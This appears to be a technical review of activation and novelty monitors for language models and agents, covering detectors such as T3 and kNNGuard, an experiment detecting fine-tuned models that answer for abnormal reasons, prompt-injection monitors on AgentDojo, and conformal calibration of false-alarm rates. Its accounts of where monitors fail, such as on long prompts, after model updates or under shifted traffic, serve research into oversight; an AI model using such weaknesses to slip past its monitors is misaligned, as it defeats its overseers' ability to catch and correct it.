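| Monitor | Unseen failures detected | Harmless Swahili flagged |
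|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With a model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |

The Mahalanobis monitor was more than fifty times as likely to flag a harmless Swahili conversation as insecure code. If one harmless conversation in a hundred were in Swahili, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to roughly 2%. Perplexity gave most of the same improvement in detection with far fewer false alarms on Swahili, which suggests that much of the novelty the Mahalanobis distance detects is unrelated to harm.

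Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check unusual inputs and add the harmless ones to the trusted data. After they added 20 Swahili conversations, the monitor flagged 7.6% of the remaining Swahili conversations, and its average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. That is a large improvement for 20 examples, but the false-alarm rate for Swahili speakers is still several times the 1% target. Developers also have to discover each new kind of harmless input, usually through a burst of false alarms. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test whether the added examples make those look familiar to the monitor too.

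The remedy works only for false alarms. If a harmful conversation already looks familiar, adding trusted examples can't make it look strange, and might put one even closer to it.

### Typical text and atypical text

Ganguly and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that attacks on language models must depart from ordinary language to work, so a monitor that models ordinary text doesn't need examples of harm. Their detector, T3, uses sentence embeddings from three separate models, so it measures novelty in the text, not in the activations of the model it protects.

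T3 takes four measurements of a new text's neighbours in each of three embedding models. It draws a ball around each reference text, reaching that text's $k$-th nearest other reference text, and records whether the new text falls inside any of these balls and how many. It also draws a ball around the new text, reaching the $k$-th nearest of the other texts under test, and records whether this ball contains any reference texts and what share of them. A statistical model fitted to safe text combines the twelve numbers into one score.

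On one benchmark of offensive posts, the better version of T3 caught 95% of harmful texts while flagging 2% of safe ones. At the same detection rate, Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, flagged 52% of safe texts, and plain neighbour distance on sentence embeddings flagged 90%.

Much of T3's advantage comes from the two counts that use other texts under test. When Ganguly and colleagues removed them, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% across four benchmarks. These counts make a text's score depend on what else is in the test. Suppose a harmful prompt is 1.0 away from the nearest reference text. In a benchmark with thousands of similar harmful prompts, its $k$-th nearest neighbour under test might be only 0.5 away, so its ball contains no reference texts and the prompt looks atypical. If the same prompt arrives among ordinary traffic, the $k$-th neighbour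 may be 1.1 away, so the ball contains a reference text and the prompt looks more typical.

Detection is therefore easier on a benchmark full of harmful prompts than on a service where one request in 100,000 is harmful. T3 partly tests whole batches, which is a different task from judging one request at a time.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested plain neighbour distance on six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, where it did worse than on offensive language. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on four of the six. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, it was only 0.22, which means that a random harmful prompt looked more typical than a random safe one nearly four times out of five. A likely reason is that a harmful request can be a short, plainly worded question, whereas the safe texts include long and unusual instructions. T3 did better, but its two versions scored about 0.96 and 0.97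 on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and only 0.61 and 0.73 on BeaverTails.

The Mahalanobis distance also looked weaker in this wider comparison. It separated harmless from toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944 in the whitening example, but scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on the six toxicity benchmarks, below plain neighbour distance on all of them.

The idea that attacks must be atypical therefore holds for some attacks, such as those that use strange text to hide a request in a cipher, but may not hold for a harmful question asked plainly.

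### Why T3 seems to handle other languages

T3's results across languages seem to contradict MOOD. On a benchmark of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the AUROC of one version of T3 stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves a geometric signature that does not depend on language. In MOOD, changing only the language triggered an alarm on almost every conversation.

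In each language, the atypical texts in the T3 test were all harmful, with no matching set of harmless texts. A detector that flagged everything in Korean would have scored just as well on harmful Korean prompts. High and stable scores could therefore mean that the detector recognises harm in any language, or that it treats all foreign-language texts as atypical. MOOD's Swahili test can distinguish between these explanations because its conversations are harmless.

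The difference may also be partly real. Multilingual embedding models can place a sentence close to its translation, so a harmless question in Korean could land near a harmless question in English, whereas the activations in MOOD came from a classifier trained for a different purpose. Testing T3 on harmless texts in each of the 14 languages would show how much this matters.

The same gap affects the tests by subject. T3 had an AUROC of more than 0.99 on harmful requests about code and about human resources, but the safe texts came from a general collection of instructions and questions, so a detector could get a high score by recognising the subject. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly all methods can separate mathematics problems from texts about philosophy or cooking, even though the cooking texts are not dangerous.

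They did run one test with deliberately hard harmless texts, using safe prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous enough for some models to refuse them. T3 caught 95% of the toxic prompts with a false-alarm rate of 22% to 25%, but its training data included 3,500 of the difficult safe prompts. As with the Swahili conversations, the detector had been trained on harmless examples of the kind that would otherwise cause false alarms.

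Another test used pairs of responses from a data set in which people had marked the better one, which counted as safe and the other as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance. The two responses were often nearly identical, and the supposedly safe ones contained a lot of toxic language. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, with some justification. They note that T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on a set of 46 harmful requests disguised as students' questions. But trusted runs from a real service may be as messy as those response pairs. If an operator trusts a run that contains a harmful pattern, the monitor will treat that pattern as normal.

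### A reference set that includes unsafe examples

Putting harmful examples in the reference set is one way to make novelty a better indicator of harm. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) does this with the activations of an unmodified language model. Its reference set, or bank, contains examples of prompts to allow and prompts to block. An operator can change what the monitor blocks by swapping the examples, without retraining anything.

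Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. The monitor reads the last token's activation at nine layers, standardises each coordinate and rescales the result to length one. At each layer $\ell$ it finds the 13 nearest of 100 examples, half of them allowed and half blocked, and takes a weighted vote:

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}$$

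where $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a blocked example and 0 for an allowed one. If all 13 neighbours are equally far away and nine are blocked examples, the score is 9/13, or about 0.69. Layers that separate the two classes better get more weight, and the monitor combines the result with a similar vote on sentence embeddings.

This score doesn't measure novelty, because doubling every distance halves every weight and leaves the score unchanged. A prompt unlike anything in the bank can therefore get a low score if its nearest neighbours are mostly allowed examples. Papernot and McDaniel's image detector has the same property.

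Before reading the activations, kNNGuard also adds an instruction to classify the prompt, so the last token's activation can reflect the answer the model is about to give. This is a sensible way to build a filter, but good results from it are not evidence that harmful prompts are novel.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a page by the company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 score of 87.4% across six tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Results were good on the three tasks that involved keeping a coding or medical assistant on topic, with F1 between 95% and 99% and false-alarm rates of at most 0.9%. The false-alarm and miss rates added up to 26.3% on average over all six tasks, so most of the errors must have come from the other three, which were general safety, jailbreaks and attempts to plant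 instructions in a prompt. Mindgard reports a higher average F1 for kNNGuard than for two Nvidia classifiers, but it tested those only on the tasks they were designed for, so the averages aren't fully comparable.

Ronchetti rebuilt the monitor on two newer models and got weaker results for harmful content. With prompts of up to 256 tokens, the AUROC was 0.81 on one model and 0.75 on the other. On much longer prompts, the part that reads activations fell close to chance.

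This pattern fits the rest of the evidence. A coding assistant's ordinary requests differ obviously from medical questions, and neighbours in activation space reflect such differences. Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject are harder to separate, even with labelled examples of both.

### The same question, answered in two ways

In all of these tests, the harmful text differs visibly from the harmless text. Christiano's original proposal addressed a subtler case, in which the output looks normal but the model produced it for an abnormal reason. To study this case, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions a character like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, science, city populations and several other subjects.

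The detectors were trained only on Alice's easy questions. The test used hard questions with both kinds of character, and a detector had to give higher scores to the runs in which the model was answering as Bob. In the original version of the data, every normal prompt said "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without that name. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a set of 16 and used different names for training and testing. With one exception, detection was as hard or harder with the new names.

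They tried both main kinds of novelty score. The local outlier factor, a locally scaled neighbour distance, had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. Results varied by subject. Detectors were often close to perfect on arithmetic for both models, but on city populations their AUROC averaged 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, the latter no better than guessing.

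Some of the failures arose because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on three of the subjects, which left little for a detector to find. But it did learn this for city populations and for judging the sentiment of a text, and detection was poor there too. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiments, had held Llama back as a fresh test of methods developed on Mistral. It called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

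EleutherAI found that one quantity explained most of the variation. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for Alice and Bob at some layer, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the test activations together. The separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the trace in the denominator is the total variance over all coordinates. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, as Johnston and colleagues report.

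The standard normal example with 4,096 coordinates gives a similar range. A distance monitor almost always missed the shift of five standard deviations, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.006. It could usually catch the shift of 20, which corresponds to about 0.095. The match is partly luck, because real activations don't have equal and independent coordinates, but the same reason applies in both cases.

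Changing the score did little to help. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across layers and subjects. EleutherAI also tried two learned transformations of the activations, a normalising flow and a sparse autoencoder, and got nearly the same performance as with the raw activations. Most of the detectors seemed to find and miss the same differences, whereas on images the choice of score and rescaling often had a large effect.

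Causal scores estimate how much the model's answer would change if part of its computation were altered. On average they did no better than activation-based scores, but they sometimes beat chance where activation-based scores failed. This mildly supports Christiano's view that a monitor should look for changes in the reasons for a model's behavior, although simply combining the two kinds of score brought no improvement.

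An operator can't easily predict when detection will work, because calculating $S$ requires examples of the bad behaviour. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish whether more capable models are harder to monitor.

The detectors did about as well when Bob's faulty rule happened to give the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where the two characters agreed and 0.807 where they disagreed. In one sense this is what ARC wanted, since the detector responds to how the model is answering and not to the answer. But a person reviewing the alarms would see many correct answers and might well dismiss those alarms as false.

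### From rankings to false-alarm rates

An operator can check the conformal bound by counting false alarms on trusted runs that weren't used to build the monitor or set its threshold. The main experiments on MOOD, T3 and the two-character models didn't include this check.

In MOOD, Feng and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations and reported the false-alarm rate on those same conversations, so the 1% is a setting rather than a measured result. They also used test conversations to choose $\lambda$. Because only about 22 conversations determine the threshold, the rate on new conversations from the same source could easily be 0.7% or 1.4%.

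Suppose an operator collected 2,160 fresh safe conversations for calibration. For an average false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold would be the 21st largest score. For 95% confidence that the rate of this particular monitor is at most 1%, it would have to be the 14th largest, which lowers the average rate to about 0.65%. In the appendix to Feng and colleagues, average detection with the novelty score falls from 43.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate to 34.9% at 0.5%, so the stronger guarantee could cost several percentage points of detection. (The appendix figure for 1% is slightly lower than the 44.8% in the main results.)

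For T3, Ganguly and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts. Finding that threshold requires harmful texts. An operator who has only trusted runs must instead fix the false-alarm rate and accept whatever detection rate results. T3's result for a text also depends on the other texts under test, so calibration texts would need to arrive in batches with the same mix as later traffic.

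In the two-character experiments, a high AUROC can hide a high false-alarm rate. The trusted questions were easy and all the test questions were hard, so even the correctly answered test questions differed from the trusted ones. AUROC compares Alice's hard questions only with Bob's hard questions. If both groups got high novelty scores, with Bob's slightly higher, the AUROC would be excellent. But an operator who had set the threshold on the easy questions would get an alarm on nearly every hard question, including those the model answered honestly.

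## Where deployment breaks exchangeability

The bound on false alarms holds only if the next benign run could trade places with any of the calibration runs. For a monitor in use, this requires that:

- new runs come from the same mix of users and tasks as the calibration runs;
- their inputs have the same range of lengths;
- the model and everything else that affects its activations stay the same;
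- each calibration score covers the unit against which the operator counts false alarms, such as a whole run;
- acting on alarms does not change later runs.

A busy service will probably violate all of these eventually. The total variation inequality limits the effect of a small violation, but several of the violations researchers have measured were large.

### Steps, runs and the alarm unit

An agent run may contain dozens of steps, and a monitor that checks every step has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate per step is $p$ and alarms at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a benign run of $n$ steps is

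$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With a rate of 5% per step, this comes to 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

The steps of one run are rarely independent, but Gao also gives bounds for the rate per run, $R$, that hold whatever the dependence:

$$p \le R \le \min(1, np).$$

If each of ten steps has a 5% alarm rate, the share of runs with at least one alarm can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is lowest if every run that triggers an alarm does so at all ten steps, and highest if no run triggers more than one.

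An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a ten-step run could therefore allow 0.5% per step. If the steps are independent, this is only slightly stricter than necessary, since the exact limit is 0.51%. But if false alarms cluster in a few runs, the threshold will be higher than it needs to be. Real runs also differ in length, so there is no single $n$ to divide by.

A better solution is to give each run the score of its most unusual step. The monitor raises an alarm during a run exactly when that score exceeds the threshold. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their scores, however strongly the steps within a run depend on one another, and the rank proof applies to whole runs. The monitor can still raise the alarm before a run ends, at the first step that scores above the threshold.

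If each run counts as one calibration point, twenty runs of 50 steps provide only 20 points, even though they contain 1,000 activations. They support a target no lower than 5%, whereas 1,000 exchangeable activations would be enough for a marginal guarantee at 0.1%. The threshold must also exceed the most unusual step of nearly every benign run, so it rises and harmful runs become harder to catch.

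Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this kind of calibration on solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. They scored each step with a separate model instead of using activations. A correct or harmless sequence counted as a false alarm if any of its steps crossed the threshold. The false-alarm rates stayed within their targets on all the data sets. This confirms the choice of treating the whole sequence as the unit, but because the calibration and test sequences came from the same sources, it doesn't show that a threshold stays valid when traffic changes.

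They also tried a score that needs less compute, the probabilities that the monitored model assigned to its own words. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection of wrong solutions fell from over 90% to about 50%.

Some data, such as a record of a server's processor load, form one long stream with no separate runs. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) treats the latest 19 readings as one vector, scores it by its average distance to the 27 nearest earlier vectors, and ranks that score among recent ones. Consecutive vectors share 18 of their 19 readings, so one odd reading can raise 19 scores in a row. A thousand recent scores include only about 50 from vectors that have no readings in common.

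The detector raised too many false alarms. It scored −34 on a benchmark where a perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Ishimtsev and colleagues then added a rule that suppressed alarms for a while after each strong one, and the score rose to 57. A version that used single readings and one neighbour scored 54 with or without the rule. This suggests that overlapping windows caused many of the false alarms, although the number of neighbours changed too. The rule also prevents the detector from reporting a second fault that occurs soon after the first. Ishimtsev and colleagues left open how overlapping windows affect the conformal guarantee.

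A language-model monitor that averages activations over sliding windows of tokens also produces overlapping scores. Taking the highest score in each run solves the problem for this monitor, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

### An audit of four activation monitors

In October 2026, Gao published an audit of activation monitors in four settings. He set each threshold from the ranks of separate benign units, with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within its target, and then applied it to test data. The monitors predicted four different things:

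- **High-stakes messages:** whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation.
- **Refusals:** whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent will obey instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. AgentDojo is a benchmark with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tools.
- **Web agent:** whether an agent that operates customer-management software in a browser will fail at its task.

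The table gives results for monitors that used only activations. The "expected" column is the average false-alarm rate each threshold would have if the calibration and test units were exchangeable. It is below the target because each threshold includes a margin to meet the target with 95% confidence.

| Setting | Benign calibration units | Target | Expected | Actual | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
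| High-stakes messages | 69 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 50% |
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 10% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 72% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 5% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5.0% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Web agent | 23 | 5% or 10% | no threshold | no alarms | none |

The thresholds worked as intended on high-stakes messages and refusals. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, but the false-alarm rates on the other 762 were similar to those on the full set, at 1.8% and 6.4%.

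On AgentDojo, a threshold meant to produce at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7%, or 14 alarms on 75 benign cases. Gao calculates that if all the cases had been independent draws from one distribution, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The excess may have arisen because the calibration and test cases involved different user tasks. AgentDojo also combines each user task with several attacks, so some of the 100 calibration cases shared a task and may have been worth fewer than 100 independent ones. A monitor that read the visible text instead of activations had 20% false alarms, so the problem wasn't specific to activations.

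This test used an unusual unit, a set of ten attempts at the same case. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case to represent a system that retries its tasks, and scored the benign side of a case by the highest score among its safe attempts. A monitor that combined text and activations had a false-alarm rate of 20.0% with ten attempts per case, and 11.8% with one attempt and a new threshold. With one attempt, its detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten he used. Some of this variation is chance because there were so few cases, but a threshold calibrated for one unit can't be assumed to work for another.

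The difference between attempts and cases also helps explain why the monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This monitor averaged activations over the whole prompt. Its AUROC compared individual attempts, but its alarm depended on whole cases, so the highest-scoring safe attempts in the calibration cases set the threshold, and no unsafe attempt exceeded it. At the 10% setting, the monitor caught four cases. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases, so he classed even this result as insufficiently supported.

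The web agent's monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but its 23 benign calibration units were too few to certify a threshold at either target.

All of these monitors were trained on labelled examples of what they predict, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how many harmful runs a novelty score would catch. The lessons about calibration and units still apply, because the rank proof works the same way for every score.

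### New users and tasks

A novelty score can be high for new users even when the monitored model behaves as usual. Suppose an operator collects 10,000 requests from 100 employees and randomly puts half in the reference set and half in the calibration set. A typical calibration request has about 50 requests from the same person among its possible neighbours, many on the same subject. A request from a new employee has none, so it will tend to lie farther from the reference set. The threshold will be too low for new employees, and a test on more requests from the same 100 people won't reveal this.

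The operator can instead put all of each employee's requests in one set or the other. The calibration requests then resemble those of newcomers, but they come from only 50 independent people, however many requests each person made.

Robots raise a similar problem with new tasks. The monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on whole successful trajectories, each a complete attempt at a task. A robot's score may normally be higher in the middle of a task than at the start, so the monitor compares the score $s_t$ at each moment $t$ with the average $\mu_t$ and spread $\sigma_t$ of successful attempts at that moment. It reduces a trajectory to its largest deviation:

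$$D = \max_t \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The threshold on $D$ comes from calibration trajectories that were not used to estimate the averages and spreads. The alarm level can therefore vary during a task, while each trajectory still counts as one unit.

The calibrated threshold bounds the share of new successful trajectories that trigger an alarm if those trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones. When the robot's monitor has not seen a task, the calibration trajectories come from other tasks, and the paper acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately. It argues that thresholds still transfer well because successful trajectories get similar scores on seen and unseen tasks. That is plausible, but the main results average the detection rate with the share of successful trajectories that raise no alarm, so they don't show whether false alarms stayed within the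 target.

Distance scores often did worse on new tasks by that combined measure, where 50% is chance. With OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, the result for neighbour distance fell from 75.8% on seen tasks to 63.9% on unseen ones, and the result for Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% to 51.3%. With another model, neighbour distance did slightly better on unseen tasks, rising from 58.0% to 62.3%. These versions of the scores also used examples of failures, so the results are only a rough guide to how a monitor with just trusted runs would perform.

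A change of task can also make a threshold too high. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained monitors to detect planted instructions in two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two. They compared two thresholds, one set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the old applications and one set to flag 1% in the new ones. A simple text classifier caught 87% of successful attacks with the new threshold but 38% with the old one. Their activation monitor showed the opposite pattern, catching 74% with the new threshold and 82% with the old. The old threshold was probably too low for that monitor, in which case it flagged more than 1% of normal outputs. An operator who moves a monitor to a new product therefore can't assume that the old threshold will cause extra false alarms rather than missed attacks.

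### Longer inputs

The activation at the last token partly reflects the conversation's length and current position. Injection monitors can rely on this information because they are usually trained on harmful examples from the moment just after the agent reads planted text and harmless examples from other moments of the same runs. Kale and Vishwanath separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using seven numbers that describe position and length, without access to the model.

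They then tested activation monitors trained this way at the same moments in runs without planted text. At the default threshold, the monitors flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases in familiar applications and 70% in new ones. Adding harmless examples from the matching moments to the training data of a similar classifier cut its false alarm rate in familiar applications from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of harmless examples from other moments cut it only to 45%. Trusted runs for a novelty monitor should likewise come from the points in a conversation where it will read activations. If they all come from early steps, ordinary late steps may look novel.

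Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard in November 2026 measured the effect of prompt length more directly. None of kNNGuard's stored examples in this test was longer than 256 tokens. When the task was to judge whether a passage supported an answer, the part of kNNGuard that reads activations had an AUROC of 0.995 on one model and 0.992 on the other for short prompts. For prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, these fell to 0.598 and 0.513. On harmful content, the AUROC fell from 0.777 to 0.587 on the first model and from 0.706 to 0.521 on the second.

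In the passage task, the average cosine distance from a prompt to its 13 nearest stored examples rose from 0.71 to 0.87 on one model and from 0.68 to 0.84 on the other. A larger distance alone doesn't change kNNGuard's vote, but in a novelty monitor the distance is the score, so a threshold calibrated on short prompts could flag many harmless long ones. Length may not be the only cause. The passage task combines six data sets, and all the stored short examples came from one of them, so the long prompts probably differed in subject as well.

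Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini used more similar requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained activation monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for training and for setting thresholds. They made long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. The results depended mainly on how a monitor combined the tokens.

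| How the monitor combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single-token values | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

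A maximum over 900,000 tokens has far more chances to be extreme than one over a few hundred. An average can instead be too low, because the surrounding code dilutes the attack. The monitor in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, avoided both problems fairly well without training on long prompts. But its calibration did not guarantee its false-alarm rate on long prompts, which was only measured.

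A run's highest novelty score, like the highest token value, depends on length. It is a valid unit if future runs have the same range of lengths as the calibration runs. If agents start taking ten times as many steps, the highest scores will rise even if every step is ordinary.

### Model updates

A new version of a model computes different activations for the same input, but the monitor still uses the reference set and threshold from the old version. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how this affects trained monitors on two open models. He trained classifiers for four properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful or contained personal data, then updated the models without changing the classifiers.

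Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the kind of quantization. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% of cases, or 54% when Duan combined it with quantization. Classifiers for personal data were the most fragile. Across all the updates, their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for classifiers for whether the model should comply or refuse. New classifiers trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still there but had moved.

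Duan measured how well the classifiers ranked cases and how many they caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. He did not report how many false alarms the old thresholds produced, which is what conformal calibration is supposed to control.

A distance score may be more sensitive to model updates than a classifier. In the standard normal example with 4,096 coordinates, suppose an update moves every benign activation by the same amount, about 0.31 standard deviations up or down in each coordinate, for a total distance of 20. Benign runs then have the same distance scores as the harmful runs with a shift of 20, and a threshold meant for 1% false alarms could flag up to 97% of benign runs. The score of a classifier that reads a single direction would usually shift by only about 0.31 standard deviations. Real activations are less regular than this example, and an update might move them very little.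 Still, the good results for quantization are not evidence that a novelty threshold will remain valid after an update.

### When alarms change the runs

Operators usually collect calibration runs while nobody acts on alarms. Once the monitor is in use, it may pause an agent, block a request or call in a reviewer, and that response affects later events. Gao notes that his results do not apply to a system that stops at the first alarm and so prevents later attempts. Such a system would need its own calibration and test. He also cites a failure predictor that had an AUROC of 0.94 but could still make agents less successful once a system acted on its warnings. Measurements of the effect on false-alarm rates are hard to find, but it is possible to work out where the guarantee would fail.

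The monitor doesn't interfere with a run before the first alarm, so up to that point the run proceeds as it would have without a monitor. The bound on the share of benign runs with at least one alarm therefore still holds, provided that alarms in earlier runs haven't changed which runs arrive. The bound doesn't cover what happens after the first alarm. If a reviewer tells the agent to continue, for example, that message becomes part of the input to every later step, and no calibration run contained such a message.

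Alarms can also change which runs arrive. A user whose harmless request was blocked may rephrase it several times, and each version may trigger another alarm. Other users may give up and leave, which removes some unusual benign requests and lowers the observed false-alarm rate. An agent that finds one route blocked may try a less common one. These effects work in different directions, so their net effect can't be predicted from the original calibration set.

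Recalibration can make matters worse if the operator treats every run without an alarm as trusted and discards the rest. Suppose the threshold flags the most unusual 1% of benign runs. The next calibration set then lacks that 1%, and a new threshold set at the top 1% of what remains will flag about 2% of all benign runs. After $r$ thresholds set in this way, the false-alarm rate is

$$1 - 0.99^r,$$

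or about 9.6% after ten. Each calibration would appear to meet the 1% target. To avoid this, the operator has to review the flagged runs and return the harmless ones to the calibration data.

### Low averages and high rates in small groups

Because the guarantee covers only the average over all benign runs, it limits the false-alarm rate of a small group only weakly. If a group makes up a share $w$ of benign runs and the overall false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, then the group's own rate $\alpha_g$ satisfies only

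$$\alpha_g \le \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a group that makes up 5% of benign runs could have a rate of 20%, and a group that makes up 1% could trigger an alarm every time. In the Swahili test, a monitor with a nominal rate of 1% raised an alarm almost every time.

The monitor that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless short questions about computer security, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. If 1% of all prompts were short security questions and the rest were ordinary short prompts, the overall rate would be only 0.76%, even though someone who defends computer networks for a living would see far more false alarms than other users. The difference was partly deliberate. When choosing the threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily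 as those on prompts that resemble attacks, because they considered occasional errors on the latter acceptable.

At the 5% setting on AgentDojo, Gao's text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 14 harmless Slack cases, a rate of 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. With only 14 cases, the true rate for Slack could be from about 2% to 43%. Every harmful case that the monitors caught at that setting also involved Slack, and they raised no alarms in the other three applications.

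Scoring each run by its most unusual step also makes false alarms more likely in longer runs. Suppose half of all benign runs have 5 steps and half have 100, and each step's score independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. About 0.5% of the short runs and 9.5% of the long ones would trigger a false alarm. The average is 5%, so the monitor meets a 5% target, but almost all the false alarms fall on people who give the agent long tasks.

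Differences between groups also make the overall false-alarm rate unstable. If a monitor has a rate of 10% for a group that makes up 2% of benign traffic and 0.8% for everyone else, the overall rate is about 1%. If the group grows to 20% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.6%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

An operator can calibrate separately for each group, but each group needs its own calibration data. Certifying a 1% rate with 95% confidence in each of 50 languages takes at least 299 independent benign units per language, or almost 15,000 in all. The operator also has to know which groups to separate. A breakdown by language would not have revealed the high rate for security questions.

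## Calibration methods for changing traffic

When benign traffic changes, the safest remedy is to recalibrate on new trusted runs. People have to check those runs, which takes time, and the old threshold is unreliable in the meantime. Statisticians have looked for ways to keep old calibration data usable for longer, to adjust the threshold automatically, or at least to detect the change quickly. Most of this work concerns prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of answers that should contain the true one. A prediction set that omits the true answer corresponds to a novelty monitor's false alarm on a benign run, and much of the mathematics applies to both.

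### Reweighting old runs

Suppose 900 of an operator's 1,000 calibration runs are short and 100 are long, and then a product change makes half of all benign runs long. Long runs now have too little influence on the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this by giving each run a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in new benign traffic}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in old benign traffic}},$$

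where $x$ is the feature whose frequency has changed, here the length. The weighted p-value of a new run with feature $x$ and score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The weighted version has the same guarantee, that $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ for a new benign run, with any number of calibration runs. It requires independent runs and weights that are correct up to a constant factor. New short runs must also look like the old short runs, and new long runs like the old long ones. Every kind of benign run in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the old traffic.

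In the example, a short run has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a long run has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose a new long run scores lower than five calibration runs, two short and three long. Its ordinary p-value is 6/1,001, or about 0.6%, which triggers an alarm at a 1% target. Its weighted p-value is

$$\frac{5 + 2 \times 0.56 + 3 \times 5}{5 + 1{,}000} \approx 2.1\%,$$

which does not.

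Large weights make the result depend on a few runs. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, gives the effective sample size as

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size here is about 360, so the 1,000 weighted runs are about as informative as 360 fresh ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs had been long, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. The p-value of a new long run could then never be below 50/1,050, or 4.8%, so at a 1% target the monitor would never raise an alarm on a long run.

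Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. After they changed the mix of test conditions, ordinary prediction intervals with a 10% error target had an error rate of 17.8%. With the exact weights, the rate was 9.2%, but it varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample was smaller.

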